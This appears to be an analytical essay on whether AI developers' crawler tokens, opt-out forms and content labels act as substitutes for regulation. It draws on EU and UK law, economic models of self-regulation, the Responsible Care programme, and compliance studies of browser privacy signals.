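# AI developers' opt-outs, crawler tokens and content labels as a substitute for regulation, and their track record

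## Opt-outs, crawler tokens and labels, and the laws they stand in for

AI developers offer publishers, artists and users a range of controls over how AI systems use their work and data. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of the training of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, can operate one of these controls by adding two lines to robots.txt, a text file on its website that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone:

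```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

A newspaper can opt out of some of Google's AI uses by adding the lines "User-agent: Google-Extended" and "Disallow: /" to its robots.txt, the file that lists which crawlers should stay away from a site. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, and the slash stands for every page on the site. Google-Extended is a crawler token, but no crawler has that name. Google explains in its published list of crawlers that its existing programs fetch the pages and that the token serves only as a control. The newspaper therefore keeps its place in Google Search. Google undertakes not to use the articles to improve the Gemini apps or Vertex AI, its service for businesses that build on its models, or for grounding on Vertex AI, which means looking content up while a model answers a question.

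The newspaper cannot see whether Google honours the request, because Googlebot, the crawler behind Google Search, visits as before and the server's records look the same either way. The two lines also do not cover everything Google does with AI. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, points out that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, counts as a Search product, so the token does not apply to it. To stay out of AI Mode, a publisher has to use a "nosnippet" tag, which also removes its text from ordinary search results.

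A developer control is a setting, token, form or label that an AI developer builds and lets users or publishers operate on the developer's terms. Google-Extended is one example. Such a control can fill a gap in the law. It can also serve as pre-emption, which here means offering a voluntary measure to make a law less likely, weaker or later. (Lawyers also use the word for federal law overriding state law.) It is hard for outsiders to tell which purpose a control serves, because a company would announce it in much the same words either way.

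### Four kinds of control

Website owners have to apply crawler tokens and crawler names themselves. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) listed 24 AI-related names and sorted most of them by purpose. OpenAI had three: GPTBot collects training data, ChatGPT-User fetches pages to answer users' questions, and OAI-SearchBot builds a search index. A publisher has to list all three to refuse them all. Google-Extended, Applebot-Extended and Webzio-Extended had no crawler of their own. If the site owner does nothing, the crawlers may take everything they can reach.

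Robots.txt dates from the 1990s, and crawler operators choose whether to comply with it. A site can also block crawlers by technical means, but Liu and colleagues found that this could not stop Google from training AI on the site's content. Google's AI-training token has no separate crawler that a site could block, and a site that blocked Googlebot would disappear from Google Search.

The person who controls a site's robots.txt is often not the author of its content. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, notes that hosting companies, shop platforms and content management systems often write the file for thousands of sites at once. Other organisations have designed their own signals. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag for web pages, the company Spawning introduced a file called ai.txt, and the network company Cloudflare added a line for robots.txt that refuses AI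 training by any developer. An AI developer that has never promised to read these signals can ignore them unless a law requires it to check for them.

Robots.txt covers only the site that hosts it, and pictures rarely stay on one site. An illustrator's drawing may appear on a client's site, a fan page and a shop, none of which the illustrator runs. Opt-out forms instead let the artist send the developer, or an intermediary, the works to leave out of future training. The developer removes those works from its data, but works that nobody submits stay in. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study of a public registry that would record owners' refusals using digital fingerprints of the works themselves.

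User settings cover what people type into a chatbot and what their children can do with it. The user or parent chooses the setting, but only the developer can see whether its systems follow it. The default, which applies when nobody makes a choice, largely determines the outcome, and in ChatGPT's consumer version it has allowed training on conversations. Privacy laws, notably Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, already cover part of this area. Much less law applied to parental controls when developers introduced them. The families of controls also overlap. Liu and colleagues observe that a web page fetched by an assistant could reach a training set through the record of the user's conversation, even though the company does not train on fetched pages directly.

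Content labels require no action from the people they are meant to protect. The developer can mark an image, video, sound file or text as AI-made, for instance with Content Credentials, which are signed metadata recording how the file was made. Viewers see a label only if the developer adds the mark, editing software preserves it, and social media platforms preserve and display it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

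### The law behind a refusal

In the European Union, the newspaper's two lines may have legal force under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The article requires member states to let anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of material) if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), this exception applies only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

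The EU's text and data mining exception is an opt-out regime, so developers can mine a work without permission until the rightholder objects. Once the rightholder has validly reserved the work, the exception no longer applies and the developer needs permission to mine it, as the Commission told the Parliament. Google introduced its token as a request, but in Europe it can make otherwise lawful copying require a licence.

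Whether it does so in a given case is less clear. Lawenda compares five national versions of the rule. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not require any particular form. The Commission wanted an agreed list of protocols that developers must respect and consulted on one. The picture-industry association CEPIC summarises that process in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. No list had appeared by October 2026. A case on whether Article 4 applies to the training of language models was also still pending before the Court of Justice of the EU that month.

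The AI Act also places duties on developers. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of Article 53's documentation rules, but not from these two duties. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, supervises all providers, including those that have not signed the voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt.

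The United States has no equivalent statute. American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine under which courts decide case by case whether someone may copy without permission. Ana Ramalho, a copyright lawyer at Google, presented the company's position at the UN's intellectual property agency. She argued that fair use and the mining exceptions already "allow for model training", and described robots.txt and Google-Extended as additional good practice (Ramalho 2025, *WIPO Conversations on AI*). If American courts accept that fair use covers training, developers honour US publishers' opt-outs voluntarily, and copyright law gives publishers no remedy when a developer ignores them. If courts reject that argument, developers needed permission all along, and publishers did not consent by failing to opt out. More than thirty copyright lawsuits were under way when Liu and colleagues wrote.

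Liu and colleagues compare AI opt-outs with privacy signals. Clear legal duties led engineers to build a standard signal that browsers can send to websites to refuse the sale of personal data. Creators have no similarly clear rules to rely on, which may explain why no standard signal about AI use has emerged.

The United Kingdom has addressed the same question through competition law. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a conduct requirement on Google. Conduct requirements are binding rules for firms that the CMA has designated as dominant in a market. Google must let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, such as AI Overviews, and out of the fine-tuning of AI models. The requirement covers the uses that Google-Extended did not. Google has nine months to comply in full.

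### Adoption, enforcement and reversibility

Three tests apply to every control in the chapters that follow.

Adoption is the share of those entitled to use a control who use it. It can overstate or understate how many owners object. A site may carry an opt-out that its owner never chose, because a shop platform added it by default; Lawenda calls this delegated consent. An owner who has not opted out may be content, may want to appear in AI answers, or may never have heard of robots.txt.

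Enforcement is whatever makes a developer honour a control once someone has used it, whether technical blocking, outside checks, courts or regulators. Google-Extended scores poorly on the first two, for the reasons given above. The EU's training summaries were meant to help with outside checks, but in July 2026 Google (2026) described the most relevant domains crawled for Gemini by kind of site, such as educational, government, legal and research, and added that its common crawlers obey robots.txt. A newspaper cannot tell from that whether Google used its pages.

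A developer can narrow, widen or withdraw its control by editing a web page. *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023), which announced Google-Extended, described it as a way for sites to choose whether to help improve Bard (Gemini's predecessor) and Vertex AI. In Google's later documentation, the control also covers grounding. That change favoured publishers, but Google could make or reverse it alone.

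Opting out today keeps a publisher's pages out of new training runs but, as Marie Haynes explains, cannot remove what an existing model has already learned from them. The date on which a developer introduces a control therefore matters about as much as its terms. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 but did not offer its opt-out token until September, so even publishers who used it on the first day had no say over the models Google had trained before then.

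A legal duty limits a developer's freedom to withdraw a voluntary measure. Google already ran a voluntary tool that let people move their search data to other services, and in June 2026 the CMA made it a legal requirement. The tool stayed the same for users, but Google could no longer quietly drop it in the UK.

### Voluntary safety frameworks

The same companies also publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities each developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. People outside the company have no setting to change, so adoption here means how many developers have such a policy and follow it. Enforcement and reversibility keep the same meaning. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors have begun to do so. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that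 the AI Office and signatories of the EU code discussed these clauses in July 2026. The Office thought developers could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

### Controls and laws, 2022 to 2026

In Europe, the reservation rule came four years before the crawler tokens, so tokens there partly implement an existing law. Elsewhere the controls mostly came before any law, so it is more natural to suspect that developers introduced them to pre-empt regulation.

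- November 2022: DeviantArt introduces its "noai" tag. EU legislators are negotiating the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.
- April 2023: OpenAI lets ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, weeks after Italy's data protection authority restricted the service.
- July 2023: Google calls for a modern robots.txt for AI, as 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) recalls. Seven American developers promise the White House that they will develop ways to mark AI-generated content; Congress has passed no general AI law.
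- August and September 2023: OpenAI publishes the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, and Google follows with Google-Extended. The AI Act is in its final negotiations.
- June 2024: the EU adopts the AI Act, with its duty to respect reservations.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including the robots.txt commitment.
- September 2025: Cloudflare launches its general signal against AI training, and OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT. California enacts a law on companion chatbots two weeks after the parental controls appear.
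- March 2026: the European Parliament calls existing EU copyright law insufficient for generative AI. The Commission is preparing a review of the 2019 directive.
- June 2026: the CMA imposes its requirement on Google, which will extend the new controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. A week later comes a voluntary EU code on labels, which the *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announcement presents as practical help in meeting the AI Act's transparency duties.
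- August 2026: the AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and the marking duty begins for new generative systems.
- December 2026: the marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before August.

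## Theory, survey experiments and older voluntary schemes

The timing of many AI controls is consistent with companies trying to pre-empt regulation, but also with companies noticing a problem and fixing it. Chemical manufacturers and online advertisers faced the same suspicion of pre-emption long before AI developers did, and researchers have had time to study how their promises turned out.

### Why a company volunteers

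*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adapts an economic model in which an established firm keeps a rival out by investing in something, such as a bigger factory, that would make the rival's business unprofitable. In the adapted model, consumers take the rival's place. They "enter" politics when they organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. A firm can deter them by restraining itself beforehand. Its restraint leaves consumers better off whether or not they campaign, so a law would add less, and at some point the gain is too small to justify the campaign.

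A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a law requiring permission for AI training would gain publishers B = $60 million and cost the developer L = $80 million. A campaign for the law would cost publishers K = $30 million and succeed with probability p = 0.75.

If the developer offers nothing, the publishers expect to gain 0.75 × 60 − 30 = 15. They campaign, and the developer expects to lose 0.75 × 80 = 60. Now suppose the developer first offers a control that is worth v to the publishers. Winning the law would then add only 60 − v, so the publishers campaign only if

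p × (B − v) > K

The smallest control that stops them is worth v = B − K/p = 60 − 40 = 20. If that control costs 10, the developer avoids an expected loss of 60 by offering it. More generally, a control that lowers the probability of a law from p₀ to p₁ is worth offering if it costs less than (p₀ − p₁) × L.

The publishers also do better, because they get 20 for certain instead of an expected 15, and nobody spends 30 on a campaign. But they get only a third of what the law would have given them.

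The developer has to offer a better control when publishers can fight more easily. If a campaign cost them 15 instead of 30, the developer would need a control worth 40 to stop it. If it cost more than 45, they would never start one, and the developer would have no reason to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in American data on toxic chemicals. They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases. Membership is a rough measure of that threat, because the same people may also press firms as customers and neighbours.

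The publishers' gain depends on the control being what it seems. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Expected gain if publishers campaign | Gain if they accept the control |
|---|---|---|
| The control works as promised | 15 | 20 |
| Weak adoption or enforcement: the control turns out to be worth 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Easy reversal: the developer withdraws it after half its value has reached publishers | 15 | 10 |
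| The control works, but the law would also have given freelance writers 40 | 45 | 20 |

Publishers who foresaw that a control would be weakly enforced or soon withdrawn would still campaign for a law. The public therefore loses mainly when people cannot judge a control in advance. It also loses when those who would benefit from a law, like the freelance writers, have no say in whether anyone campaigns for it.

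Self-regulation can also cause delay. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models activists, firms and regulators who act over time. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but postpones action. Where no regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to avert or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. Where a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to preempt regulation, and they benefit instead.

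Firms can also have ordinary business reasons to volunteer. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article for general readers, Lyon called the sudden spread of voluntary environmental measures "strange, if not downright suspicious", but he also gave more innocent explanations. For instance, pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production, in which case cutting it saves money. A crawler token could similarly pay for itself if it made publishers less likely to sue. Pre-empting regulation becomes the better explanation when a company's offers improve as a law gets closer and lapse once the law is no longer a threat.

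### Whether voluntary measures weaken support for a law

The model assumes that people press less for regulation once a firm has acted voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with survey experiments, in which researchers vary what respondents read and compare their answers. They chose voters, activists and government officials as respondents because all three press for environmental rules. Audubon, the American bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists.

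Fairly modest voluntary programmes made ordinary voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The results for activists and officials matter most for the model, because activists pay for campaigns and officials influence whether they succeed. A company that had persuaded only ordinary voters would still face its most determined opponents.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. That condition is hard for AI developers to meet. Google, OpenAI and Apple each offer publishers a crawler name or token on their own terms, while other companies collect web pages without offering anything similar. A joint pledge, such as the commitments that seven developers made at the White House in 2023, is closer to the programmes that had the strongest effect on respondents.

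The experiments have two limitations. Respondents answered soon after reading about a programme, whereas legislators deliberate for months and hear from lobbyists on both sides. Respondents also became less supportive of severe regulation in particular, so the experiments don't show whether they would still have supported a moderate law.

In other experiments on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, however, companies' announcements of voluntary changes could raise public support for legislation. The size of the effect depended on the respondent's politics. One explanation is that an announcement draws attention to a problem people had not thought needed a law. In AI, OpenAI's parental controls did not stop California from enacting its companion chatbot law.

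### Responsible Care

Surveys measure opinions, but it is harder to establish whether companies that join voluntary schemes change what they do. Researchers have learned most about this from Responsible Care, a program founded in October 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's trade association.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, and members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

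*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes bound members. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because American antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

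King and Lenox could measure the results because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size, sector and year.

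Firms were more likely to belong to the scheme if they were larger or better known, specialised in chemicals, or polluted more than others in their sector. The finding about polluters fits adverse selection, in which a scheme that cannot turn anyone away attracts firms with poor records to hide. King and Lenox also warned of a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when every member displays the same badge.

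In King and Lenox's basic statistical models, programme members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between individual firms and facilities, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that the programme helped its members, but weaker reason to think that it made them worse.

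The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were at the start.

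Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that a shared promise is hard to keep because a scandal at one company harms the whole industry, so each company has an incentive to let the others do the work. King and Lenox add that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve by influencing public perception without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch cannot do this, because each of them suffers directly if the fish run out.

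American nuclear power companies did better with their own scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, and government regulation had dampened competition among them. The federal safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backed it. The institute twice gave its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

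Responsible Care later moved in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and judge compliance impartially. Responsible Care improved after outsiders used data that companies were legally required to disclose to show that the first version was not working.

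### Inspections and past records

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

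An earlier paper by the same two researchers examined an EPA programme in which facilities commit to finding and reporting their own violations. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less, but both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records. The reduced scrutiny is pre-emption on a small scale, since facilities that volunteered received less attention from the state. It seems to have been deserved here, because regulators had years of inspection records and relaxed only where these were good.

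King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation fails without sanctions, but Short and Toffel found that threatening sanctions made promises less reliable. Short and Toffel attribute this to motivation. A manager who volunteers freely may come to see compliance as the company's own standard, while one who volunteers under threat may do only enough to remove the threat. Selection could account for some of the result, since regulators have most reason to threaten the worst offenders. Both pairs of researchers agree that companies need outside monitoring, and Short and Toffel state that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

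If the motivation explanation is right, it counts against controls that developers offer in order to head off a law. Those developers volunteer under threat, and until recently no regulator inspected AI developers. The comparison is imperfect because a threat to fine one factory is more immediate than the prospect that a legislature might regulate a whole industry.

### Browser privacy signals

Browser privacy signals are a much closer technical match for the controls that AI developers offer publishers than factory schemes are. In both cases, someone sends a machine-readable refusal to a company that profits from ignoring it, and the company decides how to respond. Privacy signals have also existed both with and without legal force.

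The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main body for web standards, adopted an early voluntary scheme called the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) as a standard in 2002. P3P let websites publish their privacy policies in a code that browsers read automatically. Nobody checked the codes, and many sites published invalid ones just to stop Microsoft's browser from blocking their cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

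Do Not Track worked in the opposite direction, with the user's browser sending the site a request not to be tracked. The major browsers began offering it in 2011. In February 2012, as the White House called for a consumer privacy law, the main American advertising coalition promised to honour the signal. Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the request by default, and the advertisers said they would not treat a default as a user's choice. Congress never passed the privacy law. In 2019 the W3C closed its working group on the signal because too few websites had adopted it. The advertisers made their promise under the threat of a law, and it lapsed after the threat had faded, as the model of pre-emption would predict. But the dispute over defaults also gave them a separate reason to withdraw.

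Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way technically, but it has legal force in some US states. The browser adds a line to each page request, telling the site not to sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to opt out of such sales, and the state's rules require businesses covered by the act to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. Eleven states now require businesses to honour GPC, according to *GPC opt out UX fails or malicious compliance*, an article by the web design firm Cloud Four.

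Few users send the signal despite its legal force. DataGrail (2026), a company that sells privacy software, reports that only 1.3% of users send either GPC or Do Not Track. Users have to turn it on in a browser that offers the setting or install a separate tool, so the figure probably reflects defaults and awareness more than how many people want advertisers to track them. A 2025 California law addresses this by requiring browser makers to build in an opt-out setting from January 2027.

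Several teams have measured whether websites obey Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* introduced an automated test that sends a GPC signal and checks whether the US Privacy String changes. Many sites use this short code to record whether a visitor has opted out. The test classified sites correctly 89% of the time. Only 54 of the 464 sites that used the code, or 12%, opted the visitor out. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, extended the method to four records of opt-out status and crawled 11,708 sites repeatedly, so the same sites can be tracked from year to year.

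A site could set the code correctly and still share the data, so other researchers looked for effects that a user would notice. Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* describes a test of 40 online retailers, carried out with researchers from Wesleyan University. After receiving a GPC signal, 12 (30%) still appeared to target the visitor with advertisements on other websites.

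In 2026, DataGrail audited 5,000 popular websites and found that at least 63% did not fully comply with universal opt-out signals such as GPC. TechRadar's *Stop selling or sharing my personal information* (2026) reports that in March the privacy-auditing company webXray found 194 online advertising services that still set tracking cookies when a user's browser sent GPC. Pixel Envy's blog post *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* adds that, according to webXray's audit, cookie banners certified by Google did not stop Google from setting cookies after a user had opted out.

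DataGrail and webXray both have a commercial interest in finding violations, since DataGrail sells software for managing consent and webXray markets its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases. A tracking cookie also does not by itself prove that a company sold anyone's data. Still, the academic and consumer tests reached similar conclusions, but they used different measures, so it is impossible to say whether compliance has improved.

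California has fined companies that ignore the signal. Its attorney general fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million in 2022, and Disney later paid $2.75 million, the largest settlement under the act according to an audit quoted by Pixel Envy. In September 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that disregard GPC. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, told companies to expect violation notices soon. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026) reports that the head of the privacy agency declined to comment on webXray's findings but welcomed the attention they brought to opt-out rights.

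Disregard of GPC therefore remains widespread after four years of fines. The model of pre-emption suggests that this is because companies compare the cost of obeying with the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. With only a handful of settlements across many thousands of websites, that expected penalty is small. Still, the fines are evidence that regulators can enforce GPC, whereas no American regulator could fine a company merely for ignoring a Do Not Track request.

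Outsiders can also test GPC, which is an advantage over most AI controls. A researcher can switch the signal on, visit a site and see which cookies arrive. DataGrail notes that regulators now routinely use the signal as an early check on a company, so it is useful for enforcement even though few consumers send it. A newspaper that lists Google-Extended in robots.txt has no equivalent test. Making the token legally binding would give the newspaper a right to complain but would not, by itself, provide evidence of a violation.

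Binding rules can weaken too. In 2020, Californians amended the state's privacy act and raised one of the thresholds for coverage from 50,000 consumers or households to 100,000, which released some smaller businesses. Under the first draft of the detailed regulations, a business should show visitors whether it had processed their opt-out signal, but the final text made this optional. California reversed that change in 2026, and businesses must now display a confirmation, according to a compliance company quoted by Cloud Four. Anyone could read and object to the draft regulations, whereas a developer has no duty to publish a draft before narrowing its own control.

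### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures arrive sooner than laws. Google's token was available to publishers nearly three years before the CMA's order on AI search features. In the economic models, self-regulation does harm by delaying laws, but this matters only where a law would otherwise have come soon. In the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI law, a weak voluntary control may not have displaced one.

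Companies can also adjust a voluntary control as the technology changes. Google extended its token to cover grounding without waiting for a change in the law. A legislator writing a rule about crawlers in 2022 would probably have thought only of training, because few people then used chatbots that look up web pages while they answer. The value of that flexibility depends on what else stops the developer from narrowing a control.

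Some companies do improve voluntarily. The facilities with clean records that joined the EPA's programme had fewer toxic accidents, and the firms in Maxwell and colleagues' data cut their emissions without a new law. Even companies that act only to avoid regulation can provide a benefit that the public would otherwise have had to campaign for. In the numerical example above, publishers do better with a control that works as promised than with an expensive campaign that may fail.

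Legislators can also borrow what companies and engineers have already built. The EU's code of practice relies on robots.txt. California's rules required businesses to honour signals of GPC's type, and a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups then worked out the details, so the regulators did not have to design a signal themselves.

GPC may now spread further in the same way. PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* reports that the W3C is turning the signal into a formal standard, and describes a study of whether GPC could communicate automated privacy choices under EU law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed revising that law.

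## Google's publisher controls in company and regulator documents

California left the technical design of its privacy signal to engineers and then required companies to obey it. In the UK, the CMA has since treated Google's publisher controls similarly. An American antitrust trial revealed some of Google's internal planning, and the CMA published its reasoning along with Google's objections. Outsiders can therefore compare what Google offered, and when, with what a regulator was preparing to require.

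### What Google-Extended left out

Google-Extended, which launched in 2023, has never let publishers opt out of AI Mode or AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. Publishers worry most about these two features because readers who find the answer in a summary may not click through to the article.

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its content out of Google's AI Overviews only by restricting its snippets, which also restricted its previews in ordinary search results. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that these snippet controls "also apply to AI Overviews".

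The token also did not cover all of Google's AI training. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified at remedies hearings in the US government's search antitrust case. Bloomberg reported that he confirmed Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out through Google-Extended. This was consistent with Google's published terms, which limited the token to the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, but a publisher could easily have missed that limit. In the January 2026 post quoted above, Google described the token as a way for websites to manage how their content is used "to train our Gemini models", and did not mention grounding or the exception for search.

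### Six options and a "hard red line"

An internal slide disclosed in the same case listed six options for how much control Google might give publishers over AI in search. Google staff had marked some of them as a "hard red line". Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that this line required publishers who wanted to appear in search results to also let their pages feed the AI features there. In a related memo, a Google product executive proposed to update "silently", without a public announcement.

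The documents show that people inside Google considered giving publishers a separate choice, that some of them thought certain versions of it unacceptable, and that someone wanted to avoid drawing attention to how Google used publishers' pages. They do not show who approved the slide or whether it became policy. Google told Bloomberg that the slide was an early list of options and did not reflect actual decisions.

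Press reports went further and inferred that Google had decided to deny publishers a choice. Google offered no separate control for AI in search until 2026, which fits that inference. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that separate choices would have made the models much harder to build. That explanation became somewhat weaker in 2026, when Google told the CMA that it could feasibly exclude opted-out pages from some of the training in question.

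The word "silently" may suggest more than the memo supports. It referred to how Google described its use of publishers' data, and software companies often revise their documentation without announcing it. Still, publishers can only refuse uses they know about, so the practice harms them even if nobody intended to deceive.

### From "exploring" to "developing"

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This is the legal term for the dominance a company must have before the CMA can impose conduct requirements on it. On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct requirement on publishers' content. According to its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), it was concerned that publishers had too little choice over how Google's generative AI used their pages, that they had too little information about this use, and that the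 AI features did not credit them properly.

Google published its post on website controls the same day. It said it was "exploring updates to our controls" that would let sites opt out of AI features in search, but it made no commitment and gave no date. It also warned that new controls must not break Search or confuse its users.

In its formal reply of 25 February, *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google denied that its recent changes to search had harmed publishers, but accepted the "potential utility" of a new control over grounding in search and a clearer explanation of Google-Extended. It opposed most of the other proposals, including rules on how it credits sources and a broad duty to explain how its AI services use content.

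On 18 March Google announced that it was "developing" the opt-out, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026) reported. This was nearly three years after Google first called for a modern robots.txt for AI, but only seven weeks after it said it was "exploring" the opt-out. Pressure from the CMA is the most plausible reason for the speed. When Google released the control in June, it mentioned both its engagement with the CMA and feedback from publishers in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

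It is less clear that Google was trying to stop the CMA from issuing an order. By February it had accepted that some control was coming, and mostly argued about its scope. Google more clearly tried to avoid regulation in another part of the same reply, which addressed the CMA's plan for a binding requirement to rank search results fairly. Google proposed instead to publicly commit to fair ranking principles, publish more information and hold an annual roundtable, and asked the CMA to reconsider this "alternative proposal". It pointed out that the CMA had already accepted Google's commitment to hold annual roundtables in a parallel case about mobile devices. The CMA imposed the ranking requirement anyway in June.

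### The requirement of 3 June 2026

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers "effective controls" over the training and grounding of its generative AI, inside and outside search. The table shows how this changes a publisher's options. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task.

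| Use of a publisher's pages | Control before June 2026 | Control under the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Grounding in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Fine-tuning the models behind AI features in search | None | Google-Extended, with a wider scope |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Snippet controls, which also affect ordinary results | A separate control, for directories from 3 December 2026 and single pages from 3 March 2027 |

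The CMA had not planned to include fine-tuning, and at a roundtable in February its officials did not think it necessary, according to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. Publishers then argued that leaving it out would create a loophole, because even if Google could no longer look up a newspaper's articles while answering a question, it could fine-tune the model on them and have it answer from what it had learned. Google objected that it also used these models to rank search results, so excluding a publisher's pages could make it worse at judging their relevance.

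The CMA sided with the publishers, partly because Google later confirmed that it could keep pages withheld through Google-Extended out of the fine-tuning of models used only for AI answers in search. Google also said that it did not expect to have to build an extra control. The binding text is a little wider than this assurance, since it covers "the models used to generate responses" in these features without limiting this to models that have no other use. Google and the CMA may yet disagree about models that also have other uses.

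A publisher that opts out cannot have its pages removed from Google models that already include them. Google said removal would not be feasible, and the CMA accepts this in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. Publishers had no control over the fine-tuning of search models before 2026, so any pages Google had already used for this purpose remain in those models.

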